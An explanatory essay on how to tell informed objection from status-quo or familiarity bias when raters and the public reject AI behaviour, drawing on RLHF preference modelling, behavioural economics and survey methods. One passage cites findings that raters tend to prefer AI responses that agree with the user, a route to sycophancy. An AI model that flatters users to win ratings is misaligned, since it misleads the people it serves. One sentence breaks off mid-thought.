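# Telling informed objection from status-quo bias when people reject AI behaviour

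## What a rejection of AI behaviour can mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on human judgement to decide how their systems should behave. They pay people to compare two answers and pick the better one, survey the public about whether a computer should decide on loans or diagnoses, and watch which products customers use. A rejection is any negative response, such as a low rating, a lost comparison, a "no" in a survey or a decision not to use the system. Some rejections are informed objections, meaning that the person understands what the developer proposes, holds the view consistently, and has a reason for it other than the proposal being new. Others look the same on a rating form but come from status-quo bias, meaning that the person favours an option because it is the current one, beyond what its merits and the expense and effort of switching explain.

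Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant to email 4,000 subscribers that prices go up tomorrow. One version of the assistant writes and sends the email. Another first replies that the shop's terms promise thirty days' notice, and asks whether the owner still wants to go ahead. A developer shows both responses to 100 raters (people who judge AI outputs, usually for pay), and 70 prefer the version that sent the email. Those 70 votes could have at least six different explanations, so they don't establish that people want assistants to follow instructions without comment.

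Some raters may have misunderstood the second response. A person skimming it could take the question for an error message or miss the line about thirty days' notice. Others may have had no view and just clicked one, because both answers looked fine and they had a long queue of comparisons to get through. Survey researchers call an answer like that a non-attitude, and something similar happens even when people's own money is at stake. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes a 1986 survey in which the American teachers' pension fund TIAA asked members how they had first split their contributions between bonds and stocks. One in four said the split had been a guess, and only one in three called it an informed choice. Other raters may simply have disliked the unfamiliar. Every assistant they have used carries out the instruction, so one that stops to ask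 feels wrong.

Other raters have reasons for rejecting the behaviour. One expects the useful warning about the notice period to arrive among twenty useless ones, because in her experience assistants that ask questions mostly ask pointless ones. This is a performance objection, which would no longer apply if the system worked well enough. Another rater thinks that the owner runs the shop and that software has no business querying the owner's decisions. That is a principled objection, which would remain even if the system worked better than the alternative. A third doesn't mind the questions but has built his working day around assistants that finish jobs unattended. He would have to relearn which jobs he can leave running overnight, and he can't tell in advance how often the new version would stop. It is reasonable for him to prefer what exists, because switching takes effort and the outcome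 is uncertain.

One person can have several of these reasons at once, but they are worth separating because different things would change them. Clearer instructions would change the mind of the rater who misread the response, and a month's use might do the same for the one who found it strange. A better track record would persuade the woman who expects useless questions, but not the rater who thinks the decision belongs to the owner.

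The shop is invented, and the nearest real measurements don't settle which explanation is most common. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that responses matching a user's views were more likely to win, which would suggest that raters like to see the user agreed with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for the same tendency in three datasets of human comparisons, measuring how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair minus how often it was the less agreeable. Preferred responses were only modestly more agreeable, and gaps in favour of agreement were common where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. A general taste for flattery is therefore a poor default explanation of the 70 votes.

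### How a rating becomes a training signal

The reasons behind a vote matter more when nobody reads each vote, as is the case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping a model's behaviour. Raters see a prompt and two responses and pick one of the responses. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

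The usual link between the choices and the numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, treats each item as having a hidden strength and each observed choice as a noisy reflection of it. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the reward gaps it assigns to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the shop example, a vote of 70 to 30 for sending the email corresponds to a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of sending it.

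The formula does not depend on why anyone voted. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward stands for whatever aspects of the response the rater was using. If raters were using familiarity, the reward measures familiarity. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that preference data are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people judge responses under particular instructions, in a cultural context, and often in a hurry.

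The same 70 votes for sending the email could reflect a strong preference among the raters who had a view, or no preference among them. Suppose 40 of the 100 raters had no view and picked at random, 20 each way. The other 60 must then have split 50 to 10 in favour of sending the email, a gap of ln 5, or about 1.6, which is nearly twice what the reward model learned. If those 40 instead all chose to send the email because they were used to that behaviour, the other 60 split 30 to 30, a gap of zero. The second case is a real possibility because of typicality bias, the tendency of raters to score conventional text higher than equally correct but less usual text.

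Another limitation of the formula is that it uses only the difference between the two rewards, so raising or lowering both by the same amount doesn't change any predicted choice. A rater who thinks no AI should be writing to the shop's customers can't express that by choosing between two AI responses.

### Status-quo bias and its sources

Samuelson and Zeckhauser were the first to demonstrate status-quo bias in controlled experiments. They gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire of decision problems, and varied whether one option was described as the status quo. In the neutral version of one problem, the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the status-quo version, the inheritance is a portfolio with a significant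 part already invested in one of these four options, and the student decides whether to leave it there. Students given this version are told that the taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant.

Municipal bonds drew 32% of students in the neutral version (9 of 28). When the inheritance was already in municipal bonds, 47% kept it there (9 of 19). When it was already in something else, only 21% moved it into municipal bonds (19 of 92). These groups are small, but 17 of the 24 options across the four-choice problems followed the same pattern, being most popular as the status quo, less popular on neutral terms and least popular as a change. Pooling all the problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option gets about 0.83 times its neutral share when something else is the status quo, and 17 percentage points more than that when it is the status quo itself. An even split between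 two options becomes roughly 59 to 41. An option that only 10% would choose on neutral terms rises to about 25%, so unpopular options gain the most from being in place. The bias was also weaker where a person's preference was stronger, which suggests that habit will have the most influence on questions that people care little about.

The effect has replicated fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the problems in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American online workers. They found the bias in the investment problem, in a choice of how to divide a safety budget and in a choice between college jobs, but little or none in a problem about the colour of a car on order. One explanation they offer is that a car buyer can change the colour with a word to the dealer and knows exactly what will arrive, whereas somebody considering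 a new job may well imagine moving house and losing friends, whether or not the question mentions it. If they are right, some of the apparent bias in the other problems comes from people sensibly considering drawbacks that the experimenters left out or thought they had ruled out.

The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied the health insurance choices of some 9,000 Harvard employees, of whom only about 3% changed plan in a typical year. That alone proves little, because people may stay with a plan they like. So they compared long-standing employees with newcomers in the same age group, who were offered the same plans but had no existing one to keep. Among 21- to 31-year-olds, 27.4% of those who had enrolled before 1980 chose the incumbent plan, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, compared with 6.4% of newcomers. Among 52- to 61-year-olds, the figures were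 50.0% and 24.7%.

This is good evidence of inertia but weaker evidence of bias. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan in 1985, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan within a year, so long-standing members could switch. The cheaper plan still let them choose their own doctor. Unlike a newcomer to the area, an employee who had seen the same doctor for ten years risked losing that doctor by joining a rival plan with its own list. The insurance records don't show which employees stayed for that reason and which never looked at the brochure.

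When a preference for the existing option is a bias, psychologists trace it to several sources. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so people count what they would give up by changing for more than what they would get. Mere exposure is the tendency to like a thing more after meeting it repeatedly. Ease of processing matters too, because people tend to think better of what they can take in without effort. Loss aversion requires a current possession or arrangement to lose, whereas exposure and ease require only that a person has met the thing, or things like it, before. Exposure and ease produce familiarity bias, which is favouring something because it is familiar, whether or not it is the current arrangement. A rater comparing two replies to somebody else's shop has nothing of her own to lose, so if her vote is biased, familiarity is the more likely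 cause.

### Reluctance as error and reluctance as judgement

Research on why people turn down automated decisions developed separately from this, and for a long time it treated the reluctance mainly as a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) named the phenomenon. Participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school applicants had gone on to do. A statistical model built from the same information also made forecasts. Beforehand, participants had either seen the model's forecasts next to the true results, made their own forecasts and seen how those turned out, done both, or done neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own).

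The model predicted more accurately than the humans in all five studies. Humans made 15–29% more error than the model on the applicants, and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the model beat the human. People lost confidence in the model after seeing it make fairly small mistakes, but mostly stayed confident in the human after seeing larger ones.

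"Error" is a fair word within that experiment, since participants were giving up money, but it fits less well outside it. The bonus depended on accuracy alone and no applicant's place depended on the answer, so a participant who thought it wrong for a formula to judge people had little reason to act on that belief. Dietvorst and colleagues list ethical worries, and the idea that algorithms are dehumanising, among the causes of aversion that earlier writers had proposed, mostly without data. Participants who had never seen the model at work were the most willing to trust it, which is the reverse of what a dislike of the unfamiliar would predict. Those who rejected the model doubted that it worked, despite good evidence that it did.

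Later writers used the term "algorithm aversion" much more broadly. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that people use it for preferring a human when the algorithm is more accurate, when nobody knows which is more accurate, and even when the human is better. They regard the aversion as an apparent mistake only where the algorithm is known to do better, and even there they allow that someone might have a good reason for wanting a human judge in a particular case. Their list of causes includes status-quo bias, moral qualms and the wish to stay in control. Using one label for all of these makes it easy to conclude that people who avoid an algorithm are being irrational.

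In *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* (2024), Hannon, Ciriello and Gal argue that the literature on algorithm aversion assumes people judge a system by its usefulness, so any refusal of a useful system looks like a defect in the person. But people, they argue, also judge technology by their values. They examine the literature through consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics, which considers character. They recast algorithm aversion as potentially principled resistance, which might even help bring such systems closer to what a society needs. Their argument is conceptual, so it shows that a refusal can be a judgement of values but not how often it is.

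There is some evidence that a good number are. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers disapprove of algorithms making morally relevant trade-offs because they find it objectionable to settle such matters by maximising outcomes. Consumers also objected to human employees making the same trade-offs when the employees had training in maximising outcomes. I find it hard to see how

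## Collecting answers that can show why people refuse

Suppose a developer asks raters to choose between an assistant's current behaviour and a new one, and 40% choose the new one. The Bradley–Terry model treats the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.40/0.60) or about −0.41, as the difference in reward, so the reward model learns to score the new behaviour about 0.41 lower than the current one.

But people may also feel a pull towards whatever they already have. Write v for how much better they think the new behaviour is on its merits, and b for the strength of the pull:

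P(new behaviour chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v − b))

The votes determine only v − b. People might think the new behaviour is worse by 0.41 and feel no pull towards the current one. Or they might think the new behaviour is better by 0.30 but feel a pull of 0.71 towards the current one, in which case 57% would choose the new behaviour if neither were current. Both accounts predict the same 40% vote for the new behaviour, as does every other pair of values with the same difference. A million more votes of the same kind would measure the −0.41 very precisely but would not show which account is right.

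### Why more watching doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the problem goes well beyond this formula. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour and wants to recover the reward function.

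They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. A rater who rejects the new assistant every time might therefore value it highly and have a planner that rejects it anyway.

That planner looks like a cheat, and the natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and simplicity turns out not to help. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

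- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst action.

Each of these needs a description of the behaviour and a few lines of code, and any explanation must contain enough to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also record how strong each bias is and where it operates, including, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. They do prove, for any reasonable programming language, that reversing a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length. The reversed version flips the sign of every value and makes the planner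 seek the worst instead of the best, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation wouldn't make the inference possible. What people say and write is behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to the reasons they give when asked. Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational conduct, which they did not get from observation alone.

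One of their examples is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be judging by her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She would call in both cases, so the call alone doesn't reveal her reason. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we assume she wants the same thing in both games. Every test of why people refuse an AI system also needs some assumption about people, and its users should know what that assumption is.

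*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a result similar to the theorem's, but with an ordinary planner instead of absurd ones. The simulated user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, and gradually learns which ones work. A user with a "static bias" misperceives a fixed share of the outcomes. For example, she might overlook one in five of the occasions when her assistant's question was useful. If the questions are useful half the time, she notices a useful one 40% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose assistant asks useful questions only 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that sees only the two users' actions can do better than guessing which is which.

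They also show that intervening can reveal a bias that observation alone misses. Suppose the observer makes the user's chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it because she discounts failures that contradict what she already believes. The same intervention reveals nothing about the user who overlooks a fixed share of successes, because she notices failures as well as anyone. A developer therefore needs some idea of which bias to look for before choosing the test.

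### Learning the bias from data

Some researchers have tried to infer people's biases and preferences together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled a person walking around a small map and choosing where to eat. In one test, the walker ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random error implies that the walker prefers doughnuts. The researchers' model also allows for temptation, in which someone who planned to go elsewhere gives in to a reward close at hand, and it gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. It could also allow for false beliefs, such as not knowing that the noodle shop is closed.

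Human volunteers explained the walker's routes in much the same terms as the model did. This agreement is reassuring, but it shows that the model's assumptions match the ones people make about one another, since there was no real walker whose preferences anyone could check. The model could also detect only the kinds of error that Evans and colleagues had built into it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid naming the biases in advance by having a neural network learn how a person plans. To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to either assume that people are close to optimal or use tasks where they already knew what the person wanted. They tested the idea on simulated agents in grid mazes and measured how much of the available reward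 someone would collect by acting on the inferred preferences. Assuming that the agents planned perfectly gave 67% on average, assuming that they were rational apart from random noise gave 80%, and learning how they planned from tasks with known preferences gave 90%.

The version without known preferences started from a planner trained to be optimal. When Shah and colleagues removed that starting point, its score fell to about 3%, so its performance depended almost entirely on the assumption of near-optimality. The network also did worse than an exact model when the agent planned perfectly, recovering 87% of the reward compared with 98%.

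These assumptions are hard to defend when people are judging an unfamiliar AI system. Assuming that their choices are close to optimal means assuming that their rejections are mostly right, which is the question at issue. Shah and colleagues themselves call it a very strong assumption that bias stays the same across tasks. The replication of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's problems is a reason to doubt it, because it found clear bias over jobs but little or none over car colours. People meeting a new behaviour are also still finding out whether they like it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a case where an observer knows only that a learner's choices come, on average, to match the best available. The observer can then recover her preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing else about how she ranks the options.

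A more recent approach uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that each choice came from a cognitive bias. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which represents how reliably a choice reflects the rater's real preference. The more likely the bias, the lower they set β. They tested this on questions written to trigger known errors, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In the simulated training data, the wrong answer was chosen three times as often as the right one. Even so, the resulting models favoured the biased answers less than models trained without the adjustment.

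Those questions have right answers, unlike the question of whether an assistant should query its owner's instructions. The adjustment also depends on which response the rater chose, so votes for one side can lose weight while votes for the other keep it. In the example of the 40% vote, suppose the judging model flags every refusal as possible status-quo bias. Halving β for the 60% who refused, and leaving it at 1 for the 40% who accepted, is enough to make the fitted reward favour the new behaviour. This would override the majority's objection even though the judging model had no independent evidence about why anyone objected.

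### Varying something besides the choice

It is better to collect the missing evidence at the start, by changing the question or recording more than the choice. Suppose the developer puts the same two behaviours to a second group of raters, but describes a company where the new behaviour is already in place. If there is no pull, 40% choose the new behaviour, as in the first group. If the pull is 0.71, it now favours the new behaviour, so the log-odds become 0.30 + 0.71 = 1.01 and about 73% choose it. The two groups give two equations, enough to solve for v and b.

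Steketee, van den Hurk and Kroesen study controversial transport policies by presenting a policy either as the existing situation or as the alternative, a method they call the counterfactual test. Changing the default can have a large effect. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), people chose between two lotteries with the same average payout, one riskier than the other. When neither was the default, about two thirds took the safer one. When the riskier lottery was the default, about two thirds kept it, even though the experimenters had added a third option meant to make the safer one look better.

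The calculation assumes that swapping the labels does not change v. It may, because the label "already in place" can be evidence about the behaviour's quality. A sensible rater may infer that other people have tried the behaviour and that someone has fixed its worst faults, and she would be right to value it more.

The choice of comparisons also affects how much the answers reveal. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who must make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are defined by how they weigh one kind of mistake against another. An observer can identify that trade-off more easily when the decisions are more uncertain, and can then do so even if the people decide imperfectly. In the shop example, nearly everyone would want the assistant to stop before emailing customers a competitor's price list. A borderline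 case, where the warning might well be needless, would reveal more about how many needless warnings a rater will accept to avoid one bad email.

### What each format keeps

The usual ways of collecting judgements differ in how much of a refusal survives.

| Format | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced paired comparison | Which of two responses lost | The reason, and any objection to both |
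| Rating scale | Strength of feeling, and low scores for both responses | The reason; people also use the numbers differently |
| "Neither" and "cannot judge" | Rejection of both responses, and the lack of a view | Why the rater chose that option |
| Written critique | The rater's own account | Whatever the rater can't put into words |
| Vote on principles | Objections to a whole kind of behaviour | How the person would settle a conflict between principles |
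| Use and non-use | What people do when it costs them something | Why they stayed away, and whether they had a choice |

Forced comparison is the standard format in RLHF and loses the most information about raters' reasons. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety, and raters who rank those aims differently will prefer different replies. The recorded choice doesn't show which aim the rater put first. In two public datasets of safety judgements, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators often used their freedom arbitrarily, meaning that they chose against the principles. Some of those annotators may have been careless and others may have cared about something the principles left out, but their choices alone don't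 show which.

The same example shows the weakness of voting on principles, even after organised deliberation. Everyone could vote for all three aims and still disagree about the reply. But such a vote lets a rater say that no AI should write to the shop's customers.

"Neither" and "cannot judge" should be separate buttons, because the first records an objection and the second records that the rater has no view. "Keep what I have now" is a third answer, different from both. Offering a way to decline may not be enough. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviews surveys that remind people they can decline all the options. In one study of novel foods, repeating the reminder before every choice reduced or removed the gap between what people said they would pay and what they did pay. In a study of forest preservation, a single reminder added nothing to a general warning about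 overstating one's willingness to pay.

Usage data reflect people's circumstances as well as their preferences, even though they seem less artificial than surveys. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learns from the reviewers of conference papers. A professor with little teaching writes 800 words per review, and a junior researcher working sixty hours a week writes 400 at midnight. If the system treats length as a sign of thoroughness, it learns mostly from the professor and serves the junior researcher badly. She then uses it less, so it learns even less from her. Someone who later looked at the usage figures could easily conclude that junior researchers dislike AI.

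### Protest answers and the status-quo constant

Environmental economists have faced a version of this problem for decades. To estimate what a cleaner river is worth to people who can't buy one, they run choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly among packages of services at different prices. One option is always to keep things as they are. People choose that option very often, and the economists have to decide how to interpret the choice.

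Lanz and Provins (2015), in *Using discrete choice experiments to regulate the provision of water services*, studied customers of an English water company. Each customer made twelve choices between the current service and two alternatives, which differed in things like the taste of the water, the risk of sewage flooding and the annual bill. Bills could fall or rise by up to £30, so the current service wasn't always the cheapest. Customers chose the current service 60% of the time, and 14% chose it all twelve times.

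The standard analysis gives each feature a weight and adds a constant for the current option. Because the features vary from one choice to the next, researchers can separate what people would pay for better-tasting water from a general preference for no change, which goes into the constant. They couldn't separate the two with a simple vote. But a large constant could mean that people like something about the present service that the survey left out, or that they are reacting to the survey itself. Lanz and Provins point out that these explanations are inherently hard to tell apart.

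They therefore asked people, before the choices, how satisfied they were with each service and whether it affected their daily lives. They also varied how they described the current service, and interviewed some people in person and others online. They concluded that individual choices of the current service mostly reflected preferences, whereas choosing it every time had more to do with difficulty understanding the task or with the way the survey presented it. In an AI survey, then, someone who keeps the current assistant in four of twelve comparisons has probably weighed the options, but someone who keeps it in all twelve may have stopped reading or may object to every alternative offered, so researchers should ask them why they kept it.

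The survey itself can produce refusals. *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments* (Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and Mariel, 2017) found that people chose the status quo more often when they faced more tasks and when the alternatives were similar. The most common format in the field, which offers two alternatives and the status quo, probably also raises the rate of status-quo choices. *Choosing not to choose*, a review of environmental studies, found a smaller status-quo effect where the choices were mentally easier.

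It also found a smaller one where researchers had excluded protest answers. A protest answer is a refusal that objects to part of the exercise, such as the tax that would pay for the policy, the body that would run it, or the idea of putting a price on nature. A true zero comes from someone who doesn't value the improvement. Both people choose to keep things as they are, so researchers ask a follow-up question about why. In two experiments on forest biodiversity, *Status Quo Effect in Choice Experiments* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2009) found that protest attitudes and attitudes to the forest itself consistently predicted status-quo choices, while the perceived difficulty of the task was a less reliable predictor.

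Researchers disagree about what to do with protesters once they have found them. SurveyEngine's *Detecting and handling protest responses in environmental DCEs*, a guide from a survey firm, reports that some would always exclude them because the exercise failed to measure their values. The guide warns that keeping protesters makes the estimated value too low, and that excluding them without justification makes it too high. Suppose that of 100 people, 70 would pay £20 each, 10 are true zeros and 20 are protesters. Counting the protesters as zeros gives an average of £14. Dropping them gives £17.50, which assumes that they value the improvement as much as the other 80 do on average. The data don't support either assumption, because the protesters never gave a value.

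The case for excluding these answers is even weaker for AI. An economist who wants the value of a forest can reasonably treat an objection to the tax as irrelevant. But a developer asking whether people accept an AI system usually needs to know if they object to the company running it or to a machine making the decision. Removing those answers would leave a sample of people who already accept both.

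Trying to talk people out of protesting carries a similar risk. *Reducing Status Quo Bias in Choice Experiments* tested an appeal to respondents about the cost part of the survey and found that it reduced status-quo bias. This was an improvement if the protests came from misunderstanding the cost, but if some people understood it and objected anyway, the appeal made a real objection harder to see.

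A more cautious practice is to keep the suspect answers and report the results with and without them. *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on how to display public transport prices, found that 122 respondents (11.3%) had chosen the same option in all eight tasks. Leaving them out barely changed the estimates, so the results did not depend on whether these respondents had been paying attention. When the two sets of results differ, the developer has to find out more about such respondents before using either set.

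### When people can't explain their choice

Follow-up questions and written critiques work only if people can put their preferences into words. Many people find that hard, which is a separate problem from whether the reasons they give are the real ones. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked American adults to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. Each then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Across 267 people, predictions based on the choices were right 74% of the time, and those based on the instructions were right 71% of the time. When the model had no information about the person, its predictions were right 65% of the time.

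Two past choices were enough to match the predictions from a person's written instructions, but only if they came from the difficult questions. This fits the earlier finding that uncertain decisions are more informative. The instructions fell short mostly because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time, so a useful description was possible. People were also poor at judging which copy predicted them better. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

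Three percentage points is a small advantage, and 28% of people did better with their written instructions. Lotteries are also simpler than most questions about how an AI system should behave. The test was whether the model could predict people's later choices, so any bias that shaped both the earlier and later choices would have counted as a preference. Someone who always favours the familiar option is easy to predict from past choices, even if she would not favour it after thinking it over.

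Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to dismiss a refusal just because it is poorly explained. A rater who rejects the assistant that stops to ask, and writes only "didn't like it", may have a consistent view about when software should interrupt her. A developer who keeps only the refusals that come with clear reasons will favour people who write well. It would be better to give the rater a few more comparisons, including some borderline ones, and see whether her choices follow a pattern.

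## Checking that raters understood and hold a stable view

A rater's refusal is evidence about a proposal only if she understood the proposal and would give much the same answer on another day. Both conditions are easy to check. If either fails, there is little point in asking whether she answered from habit or principle, because she was judging something else or had no stable view.

### Did the rater understand the proposal?

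The simplest check is to have raters describe in their own words what the AI did. If the shop assistant stopped to ask about the notice period before emailing customers, a rater who writes "it gave an error" or "it refused" has judged a different behaviour from the one proposed. Developers who ask for the description before the vote can let people read the response again. If they ask afterwards, they learn how many ordinary votes rest on a misreading. Either way, the check lets through people who copy a phrase without understanding it, and it can fail people who understood but write badly.

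Questions about consequences test more than whether a rater can recall what the assistant did. A rater might report correctly that the assistant asked a question without noticing that the emails wait until the owner replies. Asking "If the owner is away until Monday, when do the emails go out?" would show whether she had noticed. Such questions need factual answers. "Does the assistant's question protect the customers?" is unsuitable as a comprehension question because a rater can understand everything and still say no, and a developer who marked her wrong would be removing her for disagreeing.

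A general reading test doesn't show that raters understood what they were judging. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, collected judgements of how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer various requests. They first gave 202 people two questions on literacy and reading comprehension, and all of them passed. The requests that 100 of them then judged included some about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and finding weaknesses in commercial software. Someone can read those requests fluently without knowing how dangerous an answer would be.

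### Would the rater give the same answer again?

A person can understand a proposal and still have no view on it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. People without an opinion tend to answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

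Some unstable answers are constructed preferences rather than non-attitudes. A person forms a constructed preference when asked, from whatever the question makes salient. A rater who has just dealt with a customer complaint may welcome the warning about the notice period, but find it a nuisance the next day when she has a backlog to clear. Her answers vary, but each reflects something she cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks one response in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it.

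The basic check for non-attitudes is to show the same item twice. Suppose 100 raters see the shop comparison twice and 80 of them give the same answer both times. If everyone either has a fixed view or flips a coin, half of the coin-flippers will repeat their answer by chance, so the number of coin-flippers is twice the number of raters who changed their answer, or 40. This estimate assumes that nobody remembers their first answer. The check also can't detect a settled habit. If those 40 raters had all chosen to send the email because they were used to assistants doing so, they would choose it again, and all 100 would look consistent.

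Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably a break between sessions. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, and estimate that it takes 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

The repeat should also swap the positions of the two responses, because a rater who always clicks the left-hand one will look perfectly consistent if the layout stays the same. Swapping them makes her contradict herself every time.

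Rewording an item tests for constructed preferences, because someone with a settled view should judge the same behaviour the same way under a different description. The two versions have to mean the same thing. "Is this response accurate and complete?" can't stand in for "Is this response accurate?" because it adds a criterion. Giving each version to different raters takes little extra work beyond the writing, and shows which items get different ratings when reworded. To identify the raters whose answers change with the wording, the same rater has to see both versions, ideally days apart.

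Where the form has an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button, Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers not to penalise raters for using it and to track how often they use it on each item, since heavy use may mean that the item is ambiguous. Some raters will still guess rather than admit they don't know, and where pay is per item, others will press the button to get through the queue faster.

Developers can also compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries which qualities mattered to them in an AI model, then had them talk to 21 models and explain which responses they preferred. The two sets of answers were only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues point out that someone may care about safety but never mention it because none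 of her conversations raised it.

A rater can pass all these checks and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant. Suppose the form asks which response is more "helpful", and she takes the word to mean "does what I say with the least fuss". She describes both assistants correctly, knows when the emails go out, and chooses the same response however the question is phrased, as long as it uses the word "helpful". Her answers reflect a real preference for speed. To catch this, a developer has to ask what she took "helpful" to mean, or test whether people from different groups who otherwise answer alike give different answers to particular items.

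### What the checks found in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 Americans each scored the same 150 requests, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. A high score there is an objection to the assistant answering.

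The researchers used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. They found that 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these pairs the researchers considered one request worse than the other. In one of these four, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Raters scored the second 23 points higher on average, which seems sensible. The published breakdown implies that in over 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, raters gave a clearly higher score to the request that the researchers also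 considered worse.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that each made the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm score, each wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in commercial software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
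| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

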